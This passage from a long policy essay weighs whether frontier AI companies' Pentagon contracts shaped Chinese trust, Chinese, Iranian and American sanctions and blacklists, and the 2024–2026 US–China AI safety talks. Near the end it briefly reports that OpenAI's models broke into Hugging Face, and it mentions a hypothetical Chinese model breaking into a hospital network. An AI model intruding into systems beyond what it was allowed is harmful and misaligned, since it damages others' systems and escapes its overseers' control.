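Writers whose arguments depend on Anthropic's military work mostly use it to criticize Washington or to ask who controls AI in war. Writers who doubt Anthropic's good faith towards China mostly don't need the military work to make their case.

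Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic also suggests that military contracts were not the main cause of Chinese distrust. In March 2026, OpenAI had just taken on the classified work that Anthropic had lost, yet ChinaTalk reported that Beijing saw Anthropic as the most hawkish AI company. The comparison is imperfect, because the dispute put Anthropic in the news and OpenAI had also complained about Chinese copying.

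In an invented example, a Chinese analyst starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that Anthropic would treat China fairly under an international agreement. He thinks the customer ban, the lobbying and the accusations are together six times as likely from a company that would not, which alone would lower his estimate to 10%. He thinks a military contract is 0.74 times as likely from a company that would treat China fairly as from one that would not, which alone would lower it to 33%. Both together lower it to about 8%, so the contract makes little difference to his trust once he has counted the other evidence.

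The calculation treats the two kinds of evidence as independent, which is probably wrong, because a military contract is more alarming when the supplier has already named China as the opponent. 36Kr, a Chinese technology site quoted by ChinaTalk, linked the two by claiming that Anthropic had timed its accusations to help it in the Pentagon talks. The dates are consistent with that claim, but they don't show the motive.

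The two surveys and the four Fudan analyses from May and June do not discuss OpenAI's proposal for an international inspectorate, so they cannot show whether it was received less favorably after the company's military agreements.

### Censors, translators and policymakers

Chinese writers know that censors may remove what the party dislikes, so published opinion is narrower than private opinion. A scholar who thought the Pentagon's contracts were normal might see little benefit in publishing that view. But the censors do not seem to have required a single view of Anthropic, since Guancha's two columns disagreed about it and *China Daily* praised it.

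*China Daily* writes its English articles for foreigners, to whom Beijing wants to appear more responsible than the United States. The Fudan analyses are somewhat better evidence of debate inside China, because the centre also published them in Chinese on WeChat.

In November 2026 an account on Sina Finance posted *Anthropic跟美国军方有合作，AI安全还能靠得住吗？* ("Anthropic works with the US military: can we still rely on AI safety?") (利率手册, 2026). The article advised readers to worry less about any company's image and more about audits and regulation. According to a note at the end, an AI wrote it from public information, so it is not evidence of what a Chinese analyst thinks, though it suggests that somebody expected the question to attract readers.

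English-speaking readers also depend on translators, who pick the memorable lines. A dry assessment of the Pentagon's purchasing terms would be less likely to reach those readers than a sentence about the wheels of power. The largest gap in what is available in English is in military writing. If Chinese military researchers link the Pentagon awards to American state power as readily as they linked AlphaGo to it, the commentary available in English understates how much the contracts matter to war planners.

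It is also unclear whether officials read this commentary. In June, Yao and Guo objected to Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies with tighter chip controls, and in September the Foreign Ministry responded to another of his essays by condemning "threat narratives". The ministry may have listened to scholars like them, or the scholars may have been following a line the government had already set.

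## Sanctions, blacklists and target lists

The companies a government chooses to punish are better evidence of what it objects to than its public complaints. China sanctioned many American arms makers in four rounds between July 2024 and June 2026, but none of the four frontier AI companies with Pentagon awards. Iran threatened Google and OpenAI during its 2026 war with the United States, for reasons only partly related to AI. The Pentagon has labelled several of China's leading AI developers military companies without citing a military contract.

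### Anduril and Taiwan

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs sanctioned Anduril on 12 July 2024, citing a new sale of American arms to Taiwan. Anduril's partnership with OpenAI cannot have been the cause, because it came nearly five months later. The *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against U.S. Military Companies and Senior Executives* (2024) froze any assets that Anduril and five other companies held in China. It also banned three Anduril executives, including the chief executive, Brian Schimpf, from entering the country or doing business with anyone there.

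China imposed another round of sanctions on 27 December 2024, three weeks after the OpenAI partnership and seven weeks after Anthropic's agreement with Palantir. Xinhua's *China takes countermeasures against US military firms, senior execs* (2024) listed seven companies, including Saronic, which builds uncrewed boats, and the Canadian and Australian branches of Raytheon. Beijing objected to military aid for Taiwan and to passages about China in the annual US defence law. The second complaint went beyond Taiwan, which gave the ministry some room to punish other military work, but it did not sanction OpenAI, Anthropic or Palantir in this round.

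On 26 December 2025, the ministry's *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against U.S. Military-Related Companies and Senior Executives* (2025) sanctioned 20 companies and ten executives, including Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey. All four frontier AI companies had agreements with the Pentagon by then, and none was on the list. A week before the decision, Washington had announced arms for Taiwan worth more than $10 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anduril founder Palmer Luckey is among the U.S. defense execs and companies* (2025).

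Anduril sells arms to Taiwan, which was enough to sanction Luckey under the rule the ministry announced. The company's partnership with OpenAI, a year old by then, need not have been a factor. In the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on Countermeasures Against U.S. Arms Sales* (2025), the ministry promised that any company selling arms to Taiwan would "pay the price". An AI company that doesn't arm Taiwan falls outside that rule, even if it works for the Pentagon.

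These sanctions cost both sides little. The Associated Press (2024) noted that American defence companies do not sell arms to China, and Bloomberg Government's *China Slaps Symbolic Sanctions on US Firms Over Taiwan Arms Sale* (2025) called the December 2025 round largely symbolic. Sanctioning OpenAI would also have disrupted little trade, because the company does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. The ministry more likely left OpenAI out because it uses these decrees mainly to punish arms sales, or because naming a famous AI company would have started a larger quarrel.

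### China's reply to the Pentagon in June 2026

China's June 2026 sanctions are a better test because they came in a dispute over which companies count as military. On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI models, to its list of Chinese military companies. China could have responded in kind by naming Google or OpenAI.

China announced two lists on 22 June. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American entities. The Ministry of Finance barred government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies. Three days later, MOFCOM (2026) confirmed that both measures answered the Pentagon's list and described the targets as "all military-related enterprises".

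A trade bulletin published by Shenzhen's commerce authorities on 29 June lists all 56 names. They include the defence technology companies Anduril, Saronic, Shield AI and Epirus, but not Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Palantir, Microsoft or Amazon. Sixteen of the 56 had already appeared in one of the three earlier rounds over Taiwan.

The phrase "military-related" was broad enough to cover MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which produce rare earths. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told the Associated Press that most of the ten companies facing the export ban were defence companies or had close connections with the US government, through contracts or otherwise. OpenAI also has such connections. Chen also said the effect would be "quite symbolic" because the companies were not going to do business in China (Associated Press, *China sanctions 10 U.S. defense companies in tit-for-tat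 response*, 2026).

Beijing does not necessarily regard the missing companies as civilian. Palantir is missing too, although the *Global Times* had attacked it as one of America's new arms makers a year earlier. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) points out that China concentrated on sectors such as defence, where the two countries hardly trade, and on rare-earth producers trying to do without Chinese suppliers. The law firm suggests that Beijing wanted to avoid a serious escalation. President Trump had visited Beijing a month before the restrictions.

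Beijing could have applied its export ban to Google, which would have been a more serious step than freezing assets the company may not have. The ban also covers Chinese-made goods that reach a listed company through a third country, and Google presumably buys some equipment of this kind for its data centres.

On the same day, the commerce ministry also issued rules for investigating threats to China's supply chains. If a foreign organisation breaks off normal dealings with Chinese customers or discriminates against them, and this seriously harms or threatens those supply chains, the ministry can restrict the organisation's trade, investment and dealings in China.

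Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers fits the first half of that description better than any Pentagon contract does. The second half would be harder to prove, because Chinese customers have capable models of their own. Still, if Beijing wanted a legal reason to penalise Anthropic, it could probably find one without mentioning the company's military work.

In October the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry protested, asked the United States to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue and promised to take "all necessary measures", but announced none. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) contains no complaint about American AI companies' work for the US military.

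### Iran's list of 18 companies

Iran had more direct experience of American military AI than China did. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify targets and help choose weapons during the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026. It reports that Anthropic's Claude was added to Maven in late 2024. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

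On 1 March Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), the damage disrupted banks, payments and ride-hailing across the Gulf for more than a day. Later that month the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, counted 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates on Iran's target list.

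On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, threatened 18 companies by name. It accused American technology and AI companies of being "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". It warned that, from the following evening, it would attack a site belonging to one of the 18 for every assassination in Iran. It told the companies' staff to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometre to evacuate.

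bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) lists the threatened companies as Cisco, HP, Intel, Oracle, Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Nvidia, JPMorgan, Tesla, GE, Spire Solution, Boeing and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42.

The Guard's stated reason was military use of AI, but the companies it chose don't fit that reason well. Of the four companies with Pentagon awards from July 2025, only Google was on the list, which also included a bank and a printer maker. Anthropic's absence is the hardest to explain, because its model was part of the targeting system. The Guard may have left Anthropic out because Trump had just cut it off, but that would not explain the omission of OpenAI, which had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems on the same day that Trump cut Anthropic off.

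The companies' physical presence in the region explains more about the Guard's choice of targets. The Guard was threatening to destroy buildings, so it needed to name companies with buildings within range. Capacity's *Iran’s IRGC lists US tech firms as ‘potential targets’* (2026) reported that the listed companies have offices, cloud facilities and data centres in Israel and the Gulf states. Anthropic and xAI were not known for having buildings there.

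A rough calculation compares the two explanations. Suppose that a Pentagon award gave each of the four companies a 60 per cent chance of a place on the list, independently of the others. The chance that Google alone would appear is then

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04

Now suppose the Guard went by physical presence, which gave Google an 80 per cent chance, OpenAI 50 per cent, and Anthropic and xAI 10 per cent each. The chance of the same result is

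0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.32

Presence predicts the result about eight times as well. But the figures are invented, and whoever invented them already knew which company was on the list, so the real difference is probably smaller.

A presence in the region does not fully explain which companies Iran's Revolutionary Guard listed. OpenAI's Stargate data centre project had a large site in Abu Dhabi, yet OpenAI was not among the 18. Amazon was also missing, although Iran had bombed its data centres and included it in an earlier list in March. The Guard may have put the list together in a hurry. Capacity warned that nobody had independently verified a formal target list and that such statements are sometimes only symbolic.

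Military work probably played some part in the choice. Palantir makes Maven, Boeing makes warplanes, and several of the others sell to the Pentagon. But the Guard was reacting to what it believed American technology was doing to Iranians at that moment. It could judge American intentions without reading procurement notices, and companies' statements about AI safety would have made little difference.

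Iran threatened OpenAI on 3 April, when Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a brigadier general in the Guard, released a video with satellite images of the $30 billion Stargate campus. He said Iran would attack it if the United States bombed Iran's power and desalination plants, as Trump had threatened to do. Cancelling OpenAI's Pentagon agreement would not have met that condition, because only Trump could decide not to bomb the plants. Iran was using the campus as leverage, and it would have been just as useful if OpenAI had never worked for the military.

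### The Pentagon's list of Chinese companies

The United States makes the same kind of judgement about Chinese companies. Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. At first, being listed mainly harmed a company's reputation, but Congress has since added legal consequences. The Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and from 30 June 2027 it must also stop buying their products through other suppliers, except for components.

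Press and legal accounts of the June 2026 update disagree about what was new. The official Federal Register notice, *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), does not mark the additions, so readers have to compare it with the January 2025 list. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) compared them and counted 17 new parent companies and 48 new subsidiaries. All 17 parents, including Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree, appear in the official notice. The Pentagon also removed ten entities, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026) put the new total at 188.

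The Pentagon had already listed Tencent in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported, though Arnold & Porter counts it among the additions. Two memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, had never left the list, though Fortune described them as "restored" to it. The Pentagon published a version without them on 13 February 2026 but withdrew it almost at once, so the 2025 list stayed in force. DLA Piper (2026) found that the only notable difference between the February and June versions was the treatment of these two companies.

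### Evidence of military ties

The notice gives one or two sentences of reasons for each company. It lists Alibaba and Baidu for indirect affiliation with the commission that supervises state-owned companies and for affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It lists Tencent for an "indirect" affiliation with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) but does not describe that affiliation. For Unitree, the Pentagon cited indirect state ownership and the "Little Giant" label, which Beijing gives to promising smaller companies.

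The notice does not cite a military contract for any company on the list. The closest it comes is Geosun's licence for military production. Congress made affiliation with the industry ministry a ground for listing, and the Pentagon is applying that law. But the ministry regulates China's internet industry, so a tie to it is weak evidence that a company helps the army.

A listing can still persuade people who have seen no evidence. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, described the listed companies in a committee statement as "working with the Chinese military against our national interests" and wanted American exchanges to delist them.

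There is better evidence about other Chinese companies. CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and identified 1,560 winners. It studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of those companies were young. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. The largest individual suppliers were still mostly state conglomerates and institutes with long-standing ties to the PLA. CETC, CASC and Norinco won the most contracts among state-owned enterprises.

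CSET's study partly supports Washington's suspicion. If private companies regularly sell AI to the PLA, American officials are right not to assume that a private Chinese company does only civilian work. But a general pattern is weak evidence about Alibaba. CSET also found that the United States had not sanctioned the vast majority of the private suppliers and research institutions in its data. The 1260H list cannot cover all of them because it is limited to companies that operate in the United States. As a result, many companies with recorded contracts face no American restrictions, even though the list includes famous companies for which the Pentagon cites no contract.

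### Denials and lawsuits

The companies deny that they are military. Baidu called the suggestion "totally baseless". Tencent had called its own listing "a mistake", and the battery maker CATL also denied military involvement, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Alibaba denied taking part in China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of making civilian companies useful to the armed forces.

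Alibaba sued the Pentagon on 23 June in the Northern District of California, the federal court that was also hearing Anthropic's case. According to the Shenzhen bulletin, Alibaba says in its complaint that every shareholder with more than 5 per cent is an American financial institution, that it has never held a military production licence, and that its contracts and compliance rules forbid military use. Alibaba met Pentagon officials in January to explain its business. After the brief February listing, the company repeatedly asked them what evidence they were relying on and received no answer.

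A rule against military use is a kind of safety statement, and the Pentagon gave it less weight than Alibaba's ties to the Chinese state. Officials had some reason to do so if, as many Chinese observers assume, a Chinese company cannot refuse the army. But the Pentagon's public reasons do not address the rule, so an outsider cannot tell whether officials considered it and found it worthless or never looked at it.

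Some of the evidence may be secret. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit considered the case of DJI, the world's largest drone maker. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the judges found "no publicly stated rationale" for the claim that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The judges held that the lower court should not have upheld the claim on the unclassified record alone, and told it to reconsider.

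Other companies have had some success. In August WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company, won a preliminary injunction that blocked its listing. On 26 October a judge stopped the government from denying contracts to companies because they deal with Alibaba's lobbyists (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Alibaba had dismissed dozens of its Washington lobbyists after the June listing. It remains on the list, and its main case continues. None of these orders is a final ruling on whether a company has military ties.

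### Comparing the three governments

| | China | Iran | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Asset freezes, export and procurement bans | Threats against company sites, after strikes on Amazon's | Public list with procurement bans |
| Stated reason | Arms for Taiwan; the Pentagon's list | Assassinations; possible strikes on power plants | Ties to the Chinese state or army |
| AI developers named | None of the four with Pentagon awards | Google on the list, OpenAI in a separate threat | Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, among others |
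| Military AI contract cited | No | No, but alleged use in targeting | No |
| Other likely motives | Retaliation without escalation | Deterring further American attacks | Trade bargaining, competition in technology |

Trade bargaining may explain the timing of the American list better than new evidence does. The Pentagon withdrew the February version without a public explanation, though according to Alibaba's complaint, officials wanted to review the latest information. It issued a nearly identical list in June, a few weeks after the summit in Beijing. Given how little changed, it is reasonable to suspect that the government held the list back for the sake of the talks, but nobody has published proof.

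Each government also chose from the companies its measure could reach. Iran needed companies with buildings within range. The Pentagon removed ten entities in June because they did not operate in the United States, not because it found that they had stopped helping the Chinese army. China, by contrast, mostly sanctioned companies that had almost no business there to lose. A company's absence from any of these lists is therefore weaker evidence of a government's opinion than its presence.

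The United States comes closest to treating a company's ties to its government as proof of the company's purpose, and its standard doesn't require a contract. If China applied the same standard, all four frontier AI companies would easily qualify for listing. In June 2026, Beijing had this precedent and a public reason to retaliate, but it still targeted arms makers and rare-earth companies rather than the AI companies.

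## Negotiations on AI after the contracts

China agreed to reopen AI safety talks with the United States about five weeks before it announced its June 2026 sanctions. The two governments held a first session in September and promised to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November the American side reported an understanding on military AI. These events suggest that the Pentagon contracts did not end China's willingness to discuss AI with Washington. But the agreements are limited in substance, as were those made before the contracts.

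### What the two sides could agree on in 2024

Expectations were low when President Biden and President Xi Jinping launched talks on AI risk in November 2023. Joe Wang, a former State Department official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit". He and other experts thought human control of nuclear weapons was the ideal subject for an agreement, since no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The first official talks took place in May 2024. The Singapore research school RSIS (2024) reported that a State Department official urged China that month to match a 2022 American commitment on human control of nuclear weapons.

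In September 2024, nearly 100 countries attended a summit in Seoul on military AI, which produced a declaration calling for human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign the declaration, although it was not legally binding (Fortune, 2024). None of the four company agreements with the American military existed yet, so they cannot explain China's decision.

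Two months later Xi accepted the nuclear principle in a meeting with Biden in Lima. The White House announced that both men wanted a human, not a machine, to decide on any use of nuclear weapons, and China's official summary included the same point, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Anthropic and Palantir had announced their partnership nine days earlier, probably too late to affect a text that diplomats must have been preparing for some time.

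The Lima understanding covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. A general could still have a model sort satellite images or draft a list of options, as long as a person made the final choice. The leaders also called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which assumes that both countries will keep developing it. The Pentagon's later contracts therefore broke no promise made in Lima. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons and that the principle was a good place to start, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

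### Three summits in 2026

The next step came eighteen months later, at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, when President Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Fudan University (2026) welcomed "a more pragmatic framework", while the American specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure that the new channels would achieve much. Chow also reported that former US officials valued the talks for what they might reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese negotiator who read that would have good reason to say little, regardless of his views on the Pentagon's suppliers.

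The talks began inside the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesman for China's commerce ministry described the September session as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the incident channel the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Economic officials rather than defence officials announced most of what followed.

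Trump meanwhile played down the talks. On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi said that day that AI needed safeguards and should stay under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) pointed out that Trump was publicly rejecting what his officials were discussing.

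Late the next day the White House announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, people outside the talks could not tell whether Beijing had agreed to report a Chinese model breaking into an American hospital's network.

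China published nearly the same two commitments in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two versions differ in small ways, so relying on only one could mislead. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November, while China promised it "in" November.

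In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, though *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, noted that neither had committed to slowing AI down. Shi and Liu (2026) reported in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* that Bessent spoke of the dialogue as still being set up. On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next session as planned for that month, and it is unclear whether the session took place.

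Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, and does not mention military AI.

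| Understanding | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on using nuclear weapons, November 2024 | White House statement | Official summary |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | White House fact sheet | Published list of eight outcomes |
| Exchange of testing methods, November 2026 | Bessent's speech | Not in the published list or the Shenzhen account |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | Not in the Shenzhen account |

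Only the first two rows are based on texts from both governments. Bessent may well have described the Shenzhen conversation accurately, but he called the military understanding one of the trip's major achievements, so he had a reason to make it sound firm. China's account of the meeting does not commit Beijing to his version, so Beijing could later describe the conversation in vaguer terms.

### Any decision or only major operations

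Bessent also described the military understanding in two ways. As quoted by AsiaOne, he first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human.

Suppose an officer orders a hundred drones into an area and lets them choose their own targets. The officer has followed the narrower rule, because a human launched the operation, but has broken the broader one, because the drones decided whom to attack. The narrower rule would permit the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support in February.

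Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding also would not obviously change what American companies may supply, since OpenAI's contract refers to the rules in force when the company signed, nine months before the presidents spoke.

### Where the companies come in

The September texts do not mention AI companies. The planned exchange on testing could still involve them, because they have extensive experience testing their own models before release. Altman had asked for shared US–Chinese testing standards earlier in September. Bessent's plan resembles that request, but the two governments had already agreed in May to hold talks, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Altman influenced them.

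In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), published by Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The frontier AI safety commitments of 2024, which China's Zhipu also signed, would be an obvious place to start. Chinese officials might object that a Pentagon supplier could exempt its military models, but they could raise this in the talks instead of staying away.

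Trump has preferred to deal with American companies separately from China. A week after Xi's visit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had dismissed cooperating with China on AI safety and had announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six American technology companies. To Beijing, that accord would look like a domestic arrangement that China can't join or check.

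Scholars have also discussed AI outside the official talks. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, and Tsinghua University took part in a public discussion of military AI in January 2025, where participants compared AI with nuclear weapons (Brookings (2025)). By then Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced defence partnerships. Brookings held another discussion in October 2026 on practical steps for the official dialogue (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). These events are evidence that experts kept discussing the subject in public, but not that Chinese participants kept meeting company staff.

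It is unclear whether Chinese participants kept meeting employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google after July 2025, or whether anyone asked those employees about their military work. Because unofficial dialogues often keep their guest lists private so that people can speak freely, a lack of public reports would not mean that the meetings had stopped. The most visible contact was Altman and Amodei's appearance before the UN Security Council, on which China has a permanent seat. Chinese diplomats could hear both men's proposals there, but the speeches were hardly a technical exchange.

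Guest lists from before and after the awards would help show whether the contracts affected invitations, especially if they included Chinese hosts' invitations to Anthropic after it lost its Pentagon work. But even a clear drop in invitations could have other causes, such as Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers two months after its award.

### Did military strength help or hinder?

One explanation for the 2026 talks is that the American military's use of AI frightened China into negotiating. American forces had used AI in the Maduro operation in January and against Iran from the end of February. Chinese planners who saw this might prefer to limit such systems before they had to face them, and American negotiators could ask for more in return.

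If that is right, China should have become more interested in limits after these operations, and should have offered something to get them. Its interest does seem to fit. China agreed to talks less than three months after the Iran campaign began, and Xi asked for human control of AI in both Washington and Shenzhen. But Chinese officials also call for human control at the United Nations, where they give up little by doing so, and party writers worry about losing control of AI for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. There is no public sign that China has offered a concession on AI.

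A strong position can also make a government less willing to negotiate. Trump wanted to leave AI where it was, and in the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Military success may have increased Beijing's interest in limits while reducing Washington's. Since an agreement needs both governments, the result could be no agreement.

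The opposite explanation is that military AI destroyed trust and kept the agreements limited. If the companies that test American models also supply the Pentagon, a Chinese official may fear that any testing method he shares will reach the Pentagon. Reporting an incident could also reveal a weakness in a model that China's own army uses. If so, both governments would probably choose commitments that disclose little and leave military subjects out of anything they sign.

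The facts fit that prediction fairly well. The incident channel has no published definition of an incident, and China's account of the Shenzhen meeting leaves out the understanding on military AI. But the earlier agreements were no more substantial. China had already refused to sign the Seoul declaration when the first company agreements were made. The 2026 commitments also cover more than the Lima understanding, which was a single principle that neither side had planned to violate.

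The same leaders negotiated every item on the September list in the same week, so the items can also be compared with each other. The AI commitments are not obviously vaguer than those on other security matters, though they should be if the contracts had damaged trust in AI talks specifically. The two militaries promised only to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", while the AI item names a month for the next meeting. The trade item is more concrete, with tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the whole Chinese statement was a page long and light on detail.

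The first explanation better accounts for why the two governments met at all, and the second for what they left out. Both explanations fit the military operations of 2026 better than the contracts of 2025. Beijing could hardly have missed the war in Iran, but a $2 million prototype order gave it little reason to change its negotiating position.

### Too many changes at once

The eighteen-month gap between Lima and Beijing doesn't show that contracts stop talks. The Pentagon made all its 2025 awards in that period, but Trump also replaced Biden and escalated a trade war with China, which answered with controls on rare earths. Any of these events could have interrupted talks on AI.

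Several changes then favored negotiations. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, suggested that Xi wanted to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. It forecast four meetings between the two presidents in 2026, and they would need something to announce at each one. AI had also become more alarming by September, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and leading companies called for a slowdown.

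Trump postponed his visit to Beijing from early April to May because of the conflict with Iran, according to the Wikipedia article *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*. A researcher who looked for effects of military AI from the start of that war onward would find a delay followed by an agreement, but both could have happened even if American forces had used no AI in Iran.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The presidents met anyway but did not resolve their dispute over chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If talks can continue after a measure aimed at China's own AI industry, the fact that they continued after the Pentagon contracts is weaker evidence that Beijing considered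 the contracts harmless.

The contracts' effect on AI cooperation is hard to separate from the effect of summits. Suppose an analyst rates cooperation at 3 out of 10 for 2024 and 4 for 2026. If frequent summits alone would have raised the score by 3 points, something else, perhaps the contracts, must have lowered it by 2. If the summits made no difference, something else raised it by 1. The analyst cannot tell which happened without knowing what the summits would have achieved if the companies had never worked for the Pentagon.
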